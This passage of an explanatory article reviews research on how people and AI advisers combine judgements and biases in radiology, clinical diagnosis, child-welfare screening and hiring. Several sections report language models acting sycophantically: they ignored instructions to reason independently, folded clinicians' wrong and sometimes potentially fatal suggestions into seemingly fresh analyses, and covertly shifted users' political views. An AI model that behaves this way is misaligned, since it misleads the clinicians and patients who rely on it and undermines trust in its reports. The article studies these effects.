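Taken at face value, answering first gained 4 points when the AI was wrong and cost 2 when it was right. It would therefore pay only with an AI that is wrong more than a third of the time. This one was right on 94% of all findings. Over all findings, radiologists who saw its output at once were right 91% of the time and those who answered first 90%, a difference too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. (The 4-point gain is uncertain for the same reason.)

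Radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed. They kept their judgement separate but missed most of the corrections that a more accurate adviser could have given them. They rated the AI as less useful than the other group did. Neither group took noticeably longer.

Whether radiologists saw the AI's flags before or after giving their own answer mattered less for urgent findings. When the AI flagged a finding that would need urgent treatment, 67% of radiologists' answers agreed with it if they saw the flag at once and 65% if they answered first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into diagnosing urgent conditions and so thought less about the flags. If so, requiring radiologists to answer first is least necessary for urgent findings,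 where an organisation would most want to require it. But the researchers added this comparison after seeing the main results.

### An AI that gets worse

Answering before seeing the AI's answer ought to be most useful when the AI is often wrong. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with an AI that deteriorated during the experiment. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. A random half saw the AI's answer first, and the other half answered first and could then revise their answer.

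The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. They then set its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual display of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. The sounds do not seem to have become harder, since the answers people gave before seeing the AI's did not become significantly less accurate, even in the last block. From the second block onwards, people were more accurate before they saw the AI's answer than after.

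Answering first made no significant difference overall. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten sounds, so every wrong answer there agreed with it. People who had answered first ended up agreeing with the AI on 48% of those sounds, compared with 35% for people who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and the difference appeared in only one block, so it may not replicate. But answering first did not bring the expected benefit even in this block, where there was the most room for it.

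Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly whether the system had changed. In the group that answered first, people became less confident in their initial answers, even though these were as accurate as before. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants took the growing disagreement as evidence that their own answers were wrong.

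That was a reasonable conclusion if they believed what they had been told. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and thinks the AI is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, she should expect the AI to be right in 86% of cases, so she should usually defer to it. If the AI is really right only half the time, it will be right in just 20% of those disagreements. Answering first shows her the disagreement, but she still has to settle it using her belief about the AI's accuracy. If that belief is out of date, thinking harder about the heart sound may not help.

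Somebody else could have detected the fault from the initial answers. If doctors alone were right on 80% of the sounds, their initial answers would have matched the AI's on about 74% of the first ten sounds and 20% of the last ten. A hospital that recorded initial answers and tracked this agreement could notice such a drop without knowing any of the correct diagnoses. The drop would be less clear in the final answers, because people had already moved towards the AI's answers.

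The two experiments failed to show a benefit for different reasons. The veterinary radiologists kept almost all of their initial answers, so they gained little from a good AI, while participants in the heart-sound trial changed too many of theirs to follow a bad one. The radiologists were specialists with a median of nine years' experience. Nearly half of the people in the heart-sound trial had no professional experience, and the 96% figure gave participants a strong reason to defer to the AI. Requiring an initial answer makes people form a separate judgement, but whether they keep it depends on their confidence in themselves and in the AI.

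### When the AI has the person's answer

Having the person answer first creates a new problem if a language model receives that answer, because the model may simply agree with it. This tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion is called sycophancy. Researchers have linked it to training models to produce responses that people rate highly. If raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

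Sycophancy raises error correlation just as the radiologist's deference did in the opening example. If the AI adopts the radiologist's answer in half of their disagreements, it is still right 80% of the time but catches only 40% of her errors. When they agree, they are right 86% of the time instead of 94%. Testing the AI alone on the same cases would not reveal this, because it would not see her answers.

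Everett, Bunning and colleagues came across the problem while testing both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Seventy American clinicians worked through up to six written patient cases with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, a model now several generations old. For 27 of them, the AI analysed the case first. The other 43 gave their own diagnoses first, then pasted them into the system with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's analysis. In both arms, the AI could then compare the two analyses and comment on where they differed.

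When they read the conversations, the researchers suspected that the AI was not following this instruction. They randomly sampled 29 cases from each arm and checked whether the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained everything the clinician had proposed. To estimate how much overlap to expect by chance, they compared the AI's analyses from the arm where it went first with the initial answers that clinicians in the other arm had given to the same cases.

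| | AI answered first | Clinician answered first |
|---|---|---|
| AI listed all three of the clinician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| AI listed all of the clinician's next steps | 24% | 52% |
| Clinicians' final score with the AI | 85% | 82% |

The sample is small (3% is one case and 48% is fourteen), so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The instruction to reason independently was clearly not enough.

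The AI's advice still helped clinicians, who scored 75% with ordinary reference sources and higher with the AI, whether they or the AI answered first. The AI could repeat a clinician's three diagnoses and still add others, because it usually listed five. It also usually listed seven next steps, while clinicians had to give three. After seeing the AI's analysis, clinicians who had answered first improved their score on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. They were much more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists were.

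The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect differences much below 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, clinicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first. One would expect this if people were drawn towards the answers of a better-informed adviser, since the AI alone scored 87% overall. But that score comes from analyses the AI produced before it had any clinician's opinion. Everett and colleagues did not score the analyses it produced afterwards, so the trial doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, the AI lost by following the clinicians.

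Among clinicians who answered first, 97% said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. This confidence was partly justified, because the advice improved their scores. But the AI had read their diagnoses before responding, and in about half of the sampled cases it listed all of them. Clinicians who treated this agreement as a second opinion would have counted part of their own opinion twice.

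### When the clinician is wrong

The effect occurs in more than one model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 8 models in 21 configurations on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first analysed a case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and was again told to carry out its own analysis. The share of analyses that contained at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

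Content steering differs from open agreement. For example, a model may work a doctor's suggestions into what looks like a fresh analysis, giving her no sign that they came from her. If the model told her she was right, she could at least see that it was agreeing with her.

A clinician's suggestions can make a model's answers better or worse, depending on what they are. Models given an expert's list that contained the correct diagnosis included that diagnosis in their own answers 20.4 percentage points more often on average than they did alone. They included it 5.4 points less often than they did alone when given a misleading list that left it out, such as a clinician on the wrong track might provide.

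Steering does not necessarily improve error correction, even though the average gain is larger than the average loss. The gain comes when the clinician already has the right diagnosis on her list, and a model could achieve this gain by copying the list. The model's answer might still help her choose among her own suggestions, since the models also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often. The loss comes when she has not thought of the right diagnosis, which is when she most needs a second opinion.

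Misleading lists affected some models much more than others. GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often after receiving one, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. The drop for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 10.4 points without extended reasoning, but only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. More reasoning made no consistent difference to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A newer or more capable model may therefore be harder to mislead, but a hospital would have to test the model and setting it plans to use.

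Some of the misleading next steps could have harmed a patient, and clinicians had graded each one by how serious the harm might be. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. The models repeated the most dangerous suggestions less consistently than the milder ones, so running each case several times could help filter them out. When Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs, the average share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through fell from 32.1% to 5.3%.

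Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped. In the three models tested with such prompts, the prompts recovered the accuracy lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of expert ones. Saying that the list may be wrong gives the model a reason to check it, whereas an instruction to reason independently asks the model to disregard a list it can still see. Withholding the clinician's answer until the model has completed its own analysis is a more direct safeguard. This keeps the two judgements separate at the start but doesn't stop the model from deferring to the clinician later. In longer exchanges where the clinician argued back, some models readily changed their answers and others rarely did, and wrong arguments swayed even some that otherwise kept their answers.

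## When human and machine biases cancel and when they add up

Random error makes estimates too high in some cases and too low in others. Bias is error in a consistent direction. When a person and an AI estimate the same quantity, averaging their answers reduces random error, because one's high estimates often coincide with the other's low ones. But the average is less biased than both the person and the AI only if their biases are in opposite directions.

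Suppose a doctor overestimates patients' risk by 10 points on average and an AI underestimates it by 5. If the doctor's estimate gets a weight of *w* and the AI's gets the rest:

bias of the average = 10*w* − 5(1 − *w*) = 15*w* − 5

The biases cancel exactly when the doctor's estimate gets one third of the weight. Giving it any weight below two thirds leaves a bias smaller than the AI's. But a doctor who moved the usual 30% of the way towards the AI's estimate would still overestimate by 5.5 points, which is slightly worse than the AI alone.

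If the AI instead overestimates by 5, the bias of the average is 5 + 5*w*. Giving the AI more weight lowers this bias from 10 towards 5, but never below 5.

Averaging can still be worthwhile when the human and the AI are biased in the same direction. Expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the random error. Suppose the random errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 15 points. The AI's typical error (the root of its expected squared error) is then 15.8 points. The best average of the two overestimates has a typical error of only 12.9 points, but its bias is 7.1 points, compared with 5 for the AI alone. The average is therefore better for a doctor who cares about one patient, while the AI alone is better for a health service that adds up thousands of estimates to plan its budget, because the random errors mostly cancel out in the total and the bias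 doesn't.

Two advisers can share a bias even if their errors are uncorrelated. Correlation is calculated after subtracting each adviser's average error, so two advisers who are both 10 points too high on average can have an error correlation of 0. Predicting whether biases will cancel therefore also requires comparing average errors, separately for each group of people affected. An AI can have no bias on average even if it overestimates risk by 5 points for one group and underestimates it by 5 points for another of the same size.

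### Overriding the AI where it is wrong

People can also reduce an AI's bias by overriding it mainly when it is wrong. Suppose 80 of an AI's 100 yes-or-no recommendations are right. A person improves on the AI if she overrides wrong recommendations at more than four times the rate she overrides right ones. If she overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, the team gets 84 right. If she overrides only 30% of the wrong ones and the same 10% of the right ones, the team gets 78 right. This can work even if her bias isn't opposite to the AI's, but if she shares its bias, she is unlikely to notice the errors it causes.

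De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined such a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to predict whether a child will be placed in foster care or reported again. Staff saw a score from 1 to 20, and needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate when the predicted risk of foster care was very high. Because of a software fault, the tool counted some of the records as zero, so the scores staff saw were sometimes too low or too high, though usually not by much.

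Staff caught many of the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because more than half of the underestimated reports they investigated led to child-welfare services, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They overrode 34% of all mandatory-investigation flags and 43% of those that appeared by mistake. If every correct flag had meant that the family needed investigating, overriding at these rates would have helped only if at least about 40% of the flags were mistaken. But the score measures only some of what matters. A worker may have good reason not to investigate a high-scoring family, for instance if a colleague has just done so.

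Staff could correct for a wrong score without realising it was wrong. They had heard the call, could look up the records themselves, and had made these decisions without a score before August 2016. Some may have relied on the call and the records whatever the score was. But staff did not ignore the tool, since the share of the highest-risk reports that they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who had never worked without the tool would do as well.

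### Racial gaps in child-welfare decisions

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied racial disparities in the same county. They reported that following the tool alone would have led to investigations of Black children much more often than white children, and that workers reduced this gap. The county then told them that their data contained errors and supplied a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the corrected figures for reports where staff had a choice.

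| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

When workers used the tool, the gap was 10.8 points smaller than it would have been if the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high risk, but almost the same as before the county had the tool. The workers prevented the tool from widening the gap, but the tool did little to narrow the existing gap, so the two biases did not cancel.

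The correction also reversed a result about accuracy. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and workers using it were right for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also consider the measure doubtful, because an investigation can affect the outcome that the tool predicts and because workers are not trying to predict that outcome.

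A later randomised trial provides better evidence that human and machine biases can offset each other. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a similar tool with 4,681 children in another American county. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate, and for a random set of families they could consult a score from 1 to 20. The score used only the family's history with child protection, while the workers also knew what the caller had just alleged.

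Access to the score reduced later hospital admissions for injuries by 21% (p = 0.068), although the teams did not investigate more families overall or high-scoring families more often. Their notes suggest they paid more attention to who was in the family and what had changed since earlier reports. The benefit came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

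Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk scores far more often than other children with similar scores, but with it they investigated both groups at about the same rate. The score alone would have had a different bias. If the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated more Hispanic children and more children from low-income families than the workers did. For every group that Grimon and Mills compared, the gap was smallest when workers decided with the score.

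The racial result is uncertain, because only 170 of the children were Black and some comparisons involve as few as 23. The score alone did not decide any family's case in the trial, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if it had. Even with assumptions that favoured the score, they found that workers with the score did at least about as well at preventing harm as the score alone would have, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the score helped workers than that workers with the score did better than the score alone.

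### Taking on a bias one didn't have

People who show no bias on their own can adopt an AI's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people use simulated AI recommendations to choose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for jobs. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people without AI, or with a neutral AI, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI moderately favoured either group, people followed it. When it was severely biased, they chose its preferred candidates about 90% of the time.

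People followed the AI both when it favoured white candidates and when it favoured others, so they weren't just using it as an excuse to act on an existing prejudice. In the averaging formula, their own bias was zero but they gave themselves very little weight, so the team was almost as biased as the AI. The recommendations were artificial, but real models can have such preferences. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models that screened résumés favoured white-associated names in 85% of cases.

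People can keep an AI's bias after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to classify images of invented tissue samples as diseased or not, depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. A supposed AI gave correct advice except on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, where it was always wrong. The mistake was easy to see, since people without the AI misclassified only about 6% of these samples.

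In an experiment with 199 people, those who had the AI's advice misclassified 35% of the samples. After the advice stopped, they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% in the group that had never had it. The researchers also included 5 samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of these in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 among the others. The people who had used the AI may have needed time to start looking carefully again, but inattention alone wouldn't explain why they leaned in that direction.

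Practising first without the AI did not protect people from its errors. In a further experiment, people who began alone misclassified 7% of the 40/60 samples, then 37% once they had the AI. Those who began with the AI misclassified 37%, then 33% without it. About four in five participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. Vicente and Matute tested people immediately after the advice stopped, so how long the effect lasts is unclear. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warnings can reduce the effect.

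### How a small bias can grow

In these experiments, people at most copied the AI's bias. A bias can also grow if an AI learns from people and other people then learn from the AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people for half a second per group and asked whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

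The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it labeled 65% of new groups "more sad". They then gave its answers to 50 new people. For comparison, they repeated the process with people in place of the classifier.

| Stage | "More sad", with AI in the chain | "More sad", with only people |
|---|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| AI or people who learned from them | 65.3% | 54.8% |
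| New people, before any advice | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| The same people, during the period with advice | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The last row counts the answers people gave before they saw the advice on that group of faces, so they were not copying it. Among people with the AI, the share rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If a classifier can't predict a person's answers from the faces, it makes the fewest errors by always guessing the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the classifier on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". It then called every group more sad. When they trained it on accurate answers with a few changed to produce the same 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points. The classifier therefore turned random error in its training data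 into bias, whereas averaging the answers would have removed that error.

People also changed their answers more often when they disagreed with the AI (33% of the time) than when they disagreed with another person (11%). When the researchers described the AI as a person, people still acquired some of its bias, but less. They also acquired some bias from human answers that the researchers described as an AI's.

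The experiment shows that an AI can learn a bias from people and pass on a larger one. It covers only one round of the feedback loop, since nobody trained a second classifier on the answers of the people who had used the first. Those people ended up less biased than the AI, so a second classifier would not necessarily have been more biased than the first.

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot compared the effects of bias and random error. People estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, then saw an algorithm's answer. One algorithm was always correct, one was about 25 points too high on average, and one had random errors of the same average size. With the biased algorithm, people's average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, and it reached 5.0 in a longer version of the experiment. The random errors produced no significant bias. With the correct algorithm, people's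 average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the correct algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one had, but the measured influence was the same.

### Results that seem to confirm the AI

Doctors eventually find out how many of their patients recover, which should help them notice when an AI is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

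The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients with either label recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
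|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug useless: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the labels look right. The physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. They also left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few untreated patients to compare with the treated ones. They could have learned that the labels were wrong only by comparing patients who received the same treatment.

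This can't explain the second experiment, where physicians on average treated 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and about 70% of each group recovered. They had enough evidence to see that the drug did nothing, but they still rated it at 47. People often credit a treatment for recoveries that would have happened anyway, and the AI's labels added a second mistake to that one.

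In practice, doctors would usually know more about the disease and their patients. Trusting the labels at first was reasonable with an unfamiliar disease, especially as Vinas and colleagues had not described the AI as experimental. Keeping that trust after 60 patients is harder to justify. The experiments had no group that received the same labels from a human expert, so they don't show that physicians trusted the labels because they came from an AI.

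### What separates the two outcomes

Whether human and machine biases cancel depends first on their direction and on how much weight people give the advice. In the hiring experiment, people had no opposing bias and gave the AI's advice nearly all the weight. The child-protection teams' biases affected different groups than the score's biases did, and the teams treated the score as one piece of information among several.

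How well people can cancel an AI's bias by overriding it depends on whether they can spot its errors. The child-protection staff in Allegheny County had the call and the original records, while the physicians had only a label and the outcomes. But access to the evidence isn't enough by itself. The people who classified tissue samples could see every cell and still followed advice that contradicted what they saw, and they had no separate source that gave them a reason to doubt it. The Allegheny County staff knew that the score left out the current allegation, so they knew where to look for what it had missed.

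Feedback on results helps only if it includes cases where people did not do what the AI recommended. An organisation that investigates only high-scoring families will rarely find out which low-scoring children were in danger. It could learn more by following up a random sample of cases, regardless of score. The trial by Grimon and Mills used hospital records to follow up all the children, whatever their score. Without such results, people may learn from the AI's answers as though they were the truth. In the dot experiment, learning this way made people more accurate with one algorithm and more biased with another.

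### More accurate but less equal

AI advice can reduce error overall and still increase a bias. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Without AI, the dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary-care doctors 19%. Both groups were 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

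Advice from an AI designed to be fair across skin tones raised the accuracy of both groups of doctors by more than a third. But it widened the gap in the primary-care doctors' accuracy between skin tones. Correcting the AI's bias was therefore not enough to correct the doctors' bias. Doctors who have seen few examples of a disease on dark skin may find it harder to tell whether the AI's suggestion fits the photograph, though the result doesn't establish that this caused the wider gap.

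AI systems that do the same job can also affect bias differently. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, people matched candidates to occupations with the help of different models. The more accurate models made people more accurate, but some models reduced the bias in people's decisions and others increased it. An employer would need to test the people and the model together, because knowing the bias of either one alone isn't enough to predict the bias of the team.

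### Opposed bias on purpose

If opposite biases cancel, a designer might give people an AI that leans the other way. Lai and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Biased AI improves human decision-making but reduces trust*. In randomised trials, 2,500 people evaluated information with the help of versions of GPT-4o that had different political leanings. People with a partisan assistant performed better and showed less bias than people with a neutral one, and the benefit was greater when the assistant's views opposed their own. But participants undervalued the biased assistants and overvalued the neutral ones.

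*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes experiments in which Democrats and Republicans discussed political questions with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without knowing its leaning. Participants tended to move towards the model's position even when it opposed their own party's. Such a move may bring someone closer to the truth on a question of fact, but a question of value may have no correct answer to measure bias against. In that case, an assistant that secretly changes people's minds is manipulating them.

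An assistant whose bias is meant to offset its user's must also be matched to that user. Suppose one person's estimates are 10 points too high, another's are 10 too low, and each moves 30% of the way towards an assistant whose estimates are 10 too low. The first person ends up 4 points too high, but the second is still 10 too low. An unbiased assistant would have left both 7 points off. A designer who doesn't know which way each user leans would therefore get a lower average squared error with the unbiased assistant.

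Lai and colleagues also gave people two assistants, one biased to each side of the person's own position. With both, people's sense of how useful the assistants were largely matched how useful they really were. If people only averaged the advice, two equally and oppositely biased assistants would have the same effect as a neutral one, so averaging can't explain any advantage they have over it. Lai and colleagues found that people engaged more with partisan assistants, and suggest that neutral ones may encourage people to accept answers without much thought. If so, a visible bias helps by giving people a reason to check the advice, and an assistant that hid its bias would lose this benefit.

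## How bias enters through system design

When staff accept wrong advice from an AI, the Design of the system and the organisation's procedures can contribute to the error, as can the staff themselves. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the causes of automation bias into three groups. User causes include a person's experience with the system and trust in it. Technical causes include the interface and the feedback it gives. Organisational causes include training and procedures, such as the different rules under which the US Army and Navy operate two similar missile-defence systems, Patriot and AEGIS. Technical causes can also arise long before the interface is designed, when developers choose the training data and objective.

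### Labels that repeat the mistake

Developers usually train a classifier on past cases, each with a label that counts as the right answer. For a chest X-ray, the label often comes from a radiologist's report. Suppose an AI learns to give whichever answer most radiologists would give for each kind of image. If 30% of radiologists miss a certain kind of tumour, the AI learns to report the tumour and can correct the radiologists who miss it. If 70% miss it, the AI learns to call those images normal and will confirm the mistake. A test with labels from the same source won't reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same mistake.

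CheXpert, the classifier in the radiology experiment, learned from about 250,000 X-rays that a program had labeled using radiologists' reports. Agarwal and colleagues treated the opinions of five specialists as the truth, which was a higher standard than the program's labels, but the specialists were also reading X-rays. Medical records were little help because, even where a definitive test exists, whether a patient gets it depends on the radiologist's recommendation. If the radiologist misses an illness, the patient may never get the test that would reveal the mistake.

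In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used two blood tests to label patients for heart problems, so the labels came from outside radiology. Judged against these labels, each of five image models had information that the radiologists' reports lacked, and vice versa. If the labels had come from the reports, no model could have appeared to add any information to them.

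An accurate label can also measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

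The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so checking the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the bias. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the proportion of automatically qualifying patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost with health, the bias fell by 84%.

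Recent work with language models contains similar substitutions. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) had a model judge whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. Given the paper and its human reviews, the model matched the decision of the area chair, who makes the decision for the conference, 76.6% of the time. Adding a list of important points from the reviews raised this to 78.9%. The model got better at predicting acceptance, which was the researchers' aim. But if a conference used such a model to check its chairs, decisions that reflected their consistent prejudices would count as correct.

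Retraining an AI on reports written with its help can add its own mistakes to the labels. If the AI classifies an abnormal scan as normal and the radiologist defers to it, her report becomes a wrong label for the next version. The developers would then be training the AI partly on its own answers, recorded as the radiologist's.

### The most accurate AI and the best adviser

Training normally rewards an AI for overall accuracy, so a correct answer counts the same whether or not the user would have got it right without help. Bryan and Gans conclude from a theoretical model in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (2026) that maximising overall accuracy is generally not the best objective when people combine the AI's predictions with other information.

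In the interview with Krass, Alex Moehring proposes training AI on information that people are not already focusing on. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* summarises a discussion in which he went further, saying that a slightly weaker AI can sometimes improve the team if it learns from information independent of what the person sees. Independence helps because the person and the AI then share no evidence that could be counted twice.

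The summary gives no figures, but the model of Kong and colleagues shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a person working alone is right 76% of the time and treats any advice as independent of her own evidence. Her accuracy rises to about 77% with an AI that is also right 76% of the time but has an overlap coefficient of 0.9, and to about 81% with an AI that is right only 70% of the time but shares none of her evidence.

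In practice the gain may be much smaller. Guo, Wu and colleagues had 421 people estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI. People saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them with meaningless names and scales. One AI used all six features, with noise added to reduce its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could interpret. Both were off by about 14% on average. The first AI could have added about twice as much to people's own estimates, but it reduced their average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the second. People apparently got little of the extra benefit from a prediction that mixed new information with information they already had.

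Developers can also train an AI for one particular expert. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, built an adviser that learns which cases an expert gets wrong, how confident she is and how often she accepts advice that contradicts her. It also learns when to withhold advice. On a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of error are equally bad, contradicting her prevents an average number of errors equal to:

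P(she accepts the advice) × [P(AI is right) − P(she is right)]

The AI's advice is worthwhile if the errors it prevents outweigh the time a person spends on the disagreement. Suppose one error is as bad as the time lost to ten disagreements, and the AI is right in 80% of disagreements of a certain kind. If she accepts its advice 30% of the time, each piece of advice prevents a net 0.18 errors on average, which is more than the 0.1 needed to justify her time. If she accepts it only 10% of the time, it prevents 0.06, and the system should withhold it.

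Wolczynski and colleagues tested a personalised AI adviser with simulated experts on data about heart disease, loans and staff turnover. In one setting, the expert was right 83% of the time and an ordinary AI 78%. The ordinary AI made the team worse than the expert alone, even when disagreements carried no penalty, because the expert sometimes accepted its mistakes. The personalised adviser either improved the expert's decisions or left them unchanged. In another simulation, a doctor was right for 90% of men and 60% of women but almost certain in every case. The adviser learned to contradict this doctor only with advice that was both more accurate and more confident.

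Such an adviser does not point out errors that the expert is too stubborn to correct. This saves her time, but someone else has to catch those errors. The experts' reactions came from a model of how people accept advice, so the results show what the method can do if that model is right.

An AI that specialises in cases where a person is weak can lose her trust. It may be less accurate on cases she finds easy, and if it contradicts her on those, she may ignore its advice when she needs help. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who follows her own judgement whenever she is confident. When she is unsure, she follows the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with her on the confident cases. If it agrees on 60% of those, she follows it on only 60% of the cases where she needs help.

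One proposal is to switch between two AIs. One imitates the user's answers on cases where the user is likely to be confident, and the other specialises in the rest. In simulations based on real people's accuracy and confidence at classifying images, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with using an AI trained only for its own accuracy, although each of the two AIs was less accurate alone.

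The drawback is that the first AI's agreement gives the person no evidence that she is right, because it repeats her confident answers even when they are wrong, much as a sycophantic chatbot would. This does no harm in the simulation because the person never changes a confident answer, but a real doctor might skip a further test because the AI agreed with her.

High accuracy can also make people careless. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that online fact-checkers put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) quotes an account of Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with 181 professional recruiters, in which those with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality one or none. But weakening an AI to keep people alert is risky, because they may not pay more attention.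 An AI trained on new information may also be less accurate, but it gives its user evidence in return.

### A verdict, a flag or a probability

The same output can influence people more or less depending on its wording. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to a crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental-health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Without AI, the man's race and religion did not significantly affect their choices.

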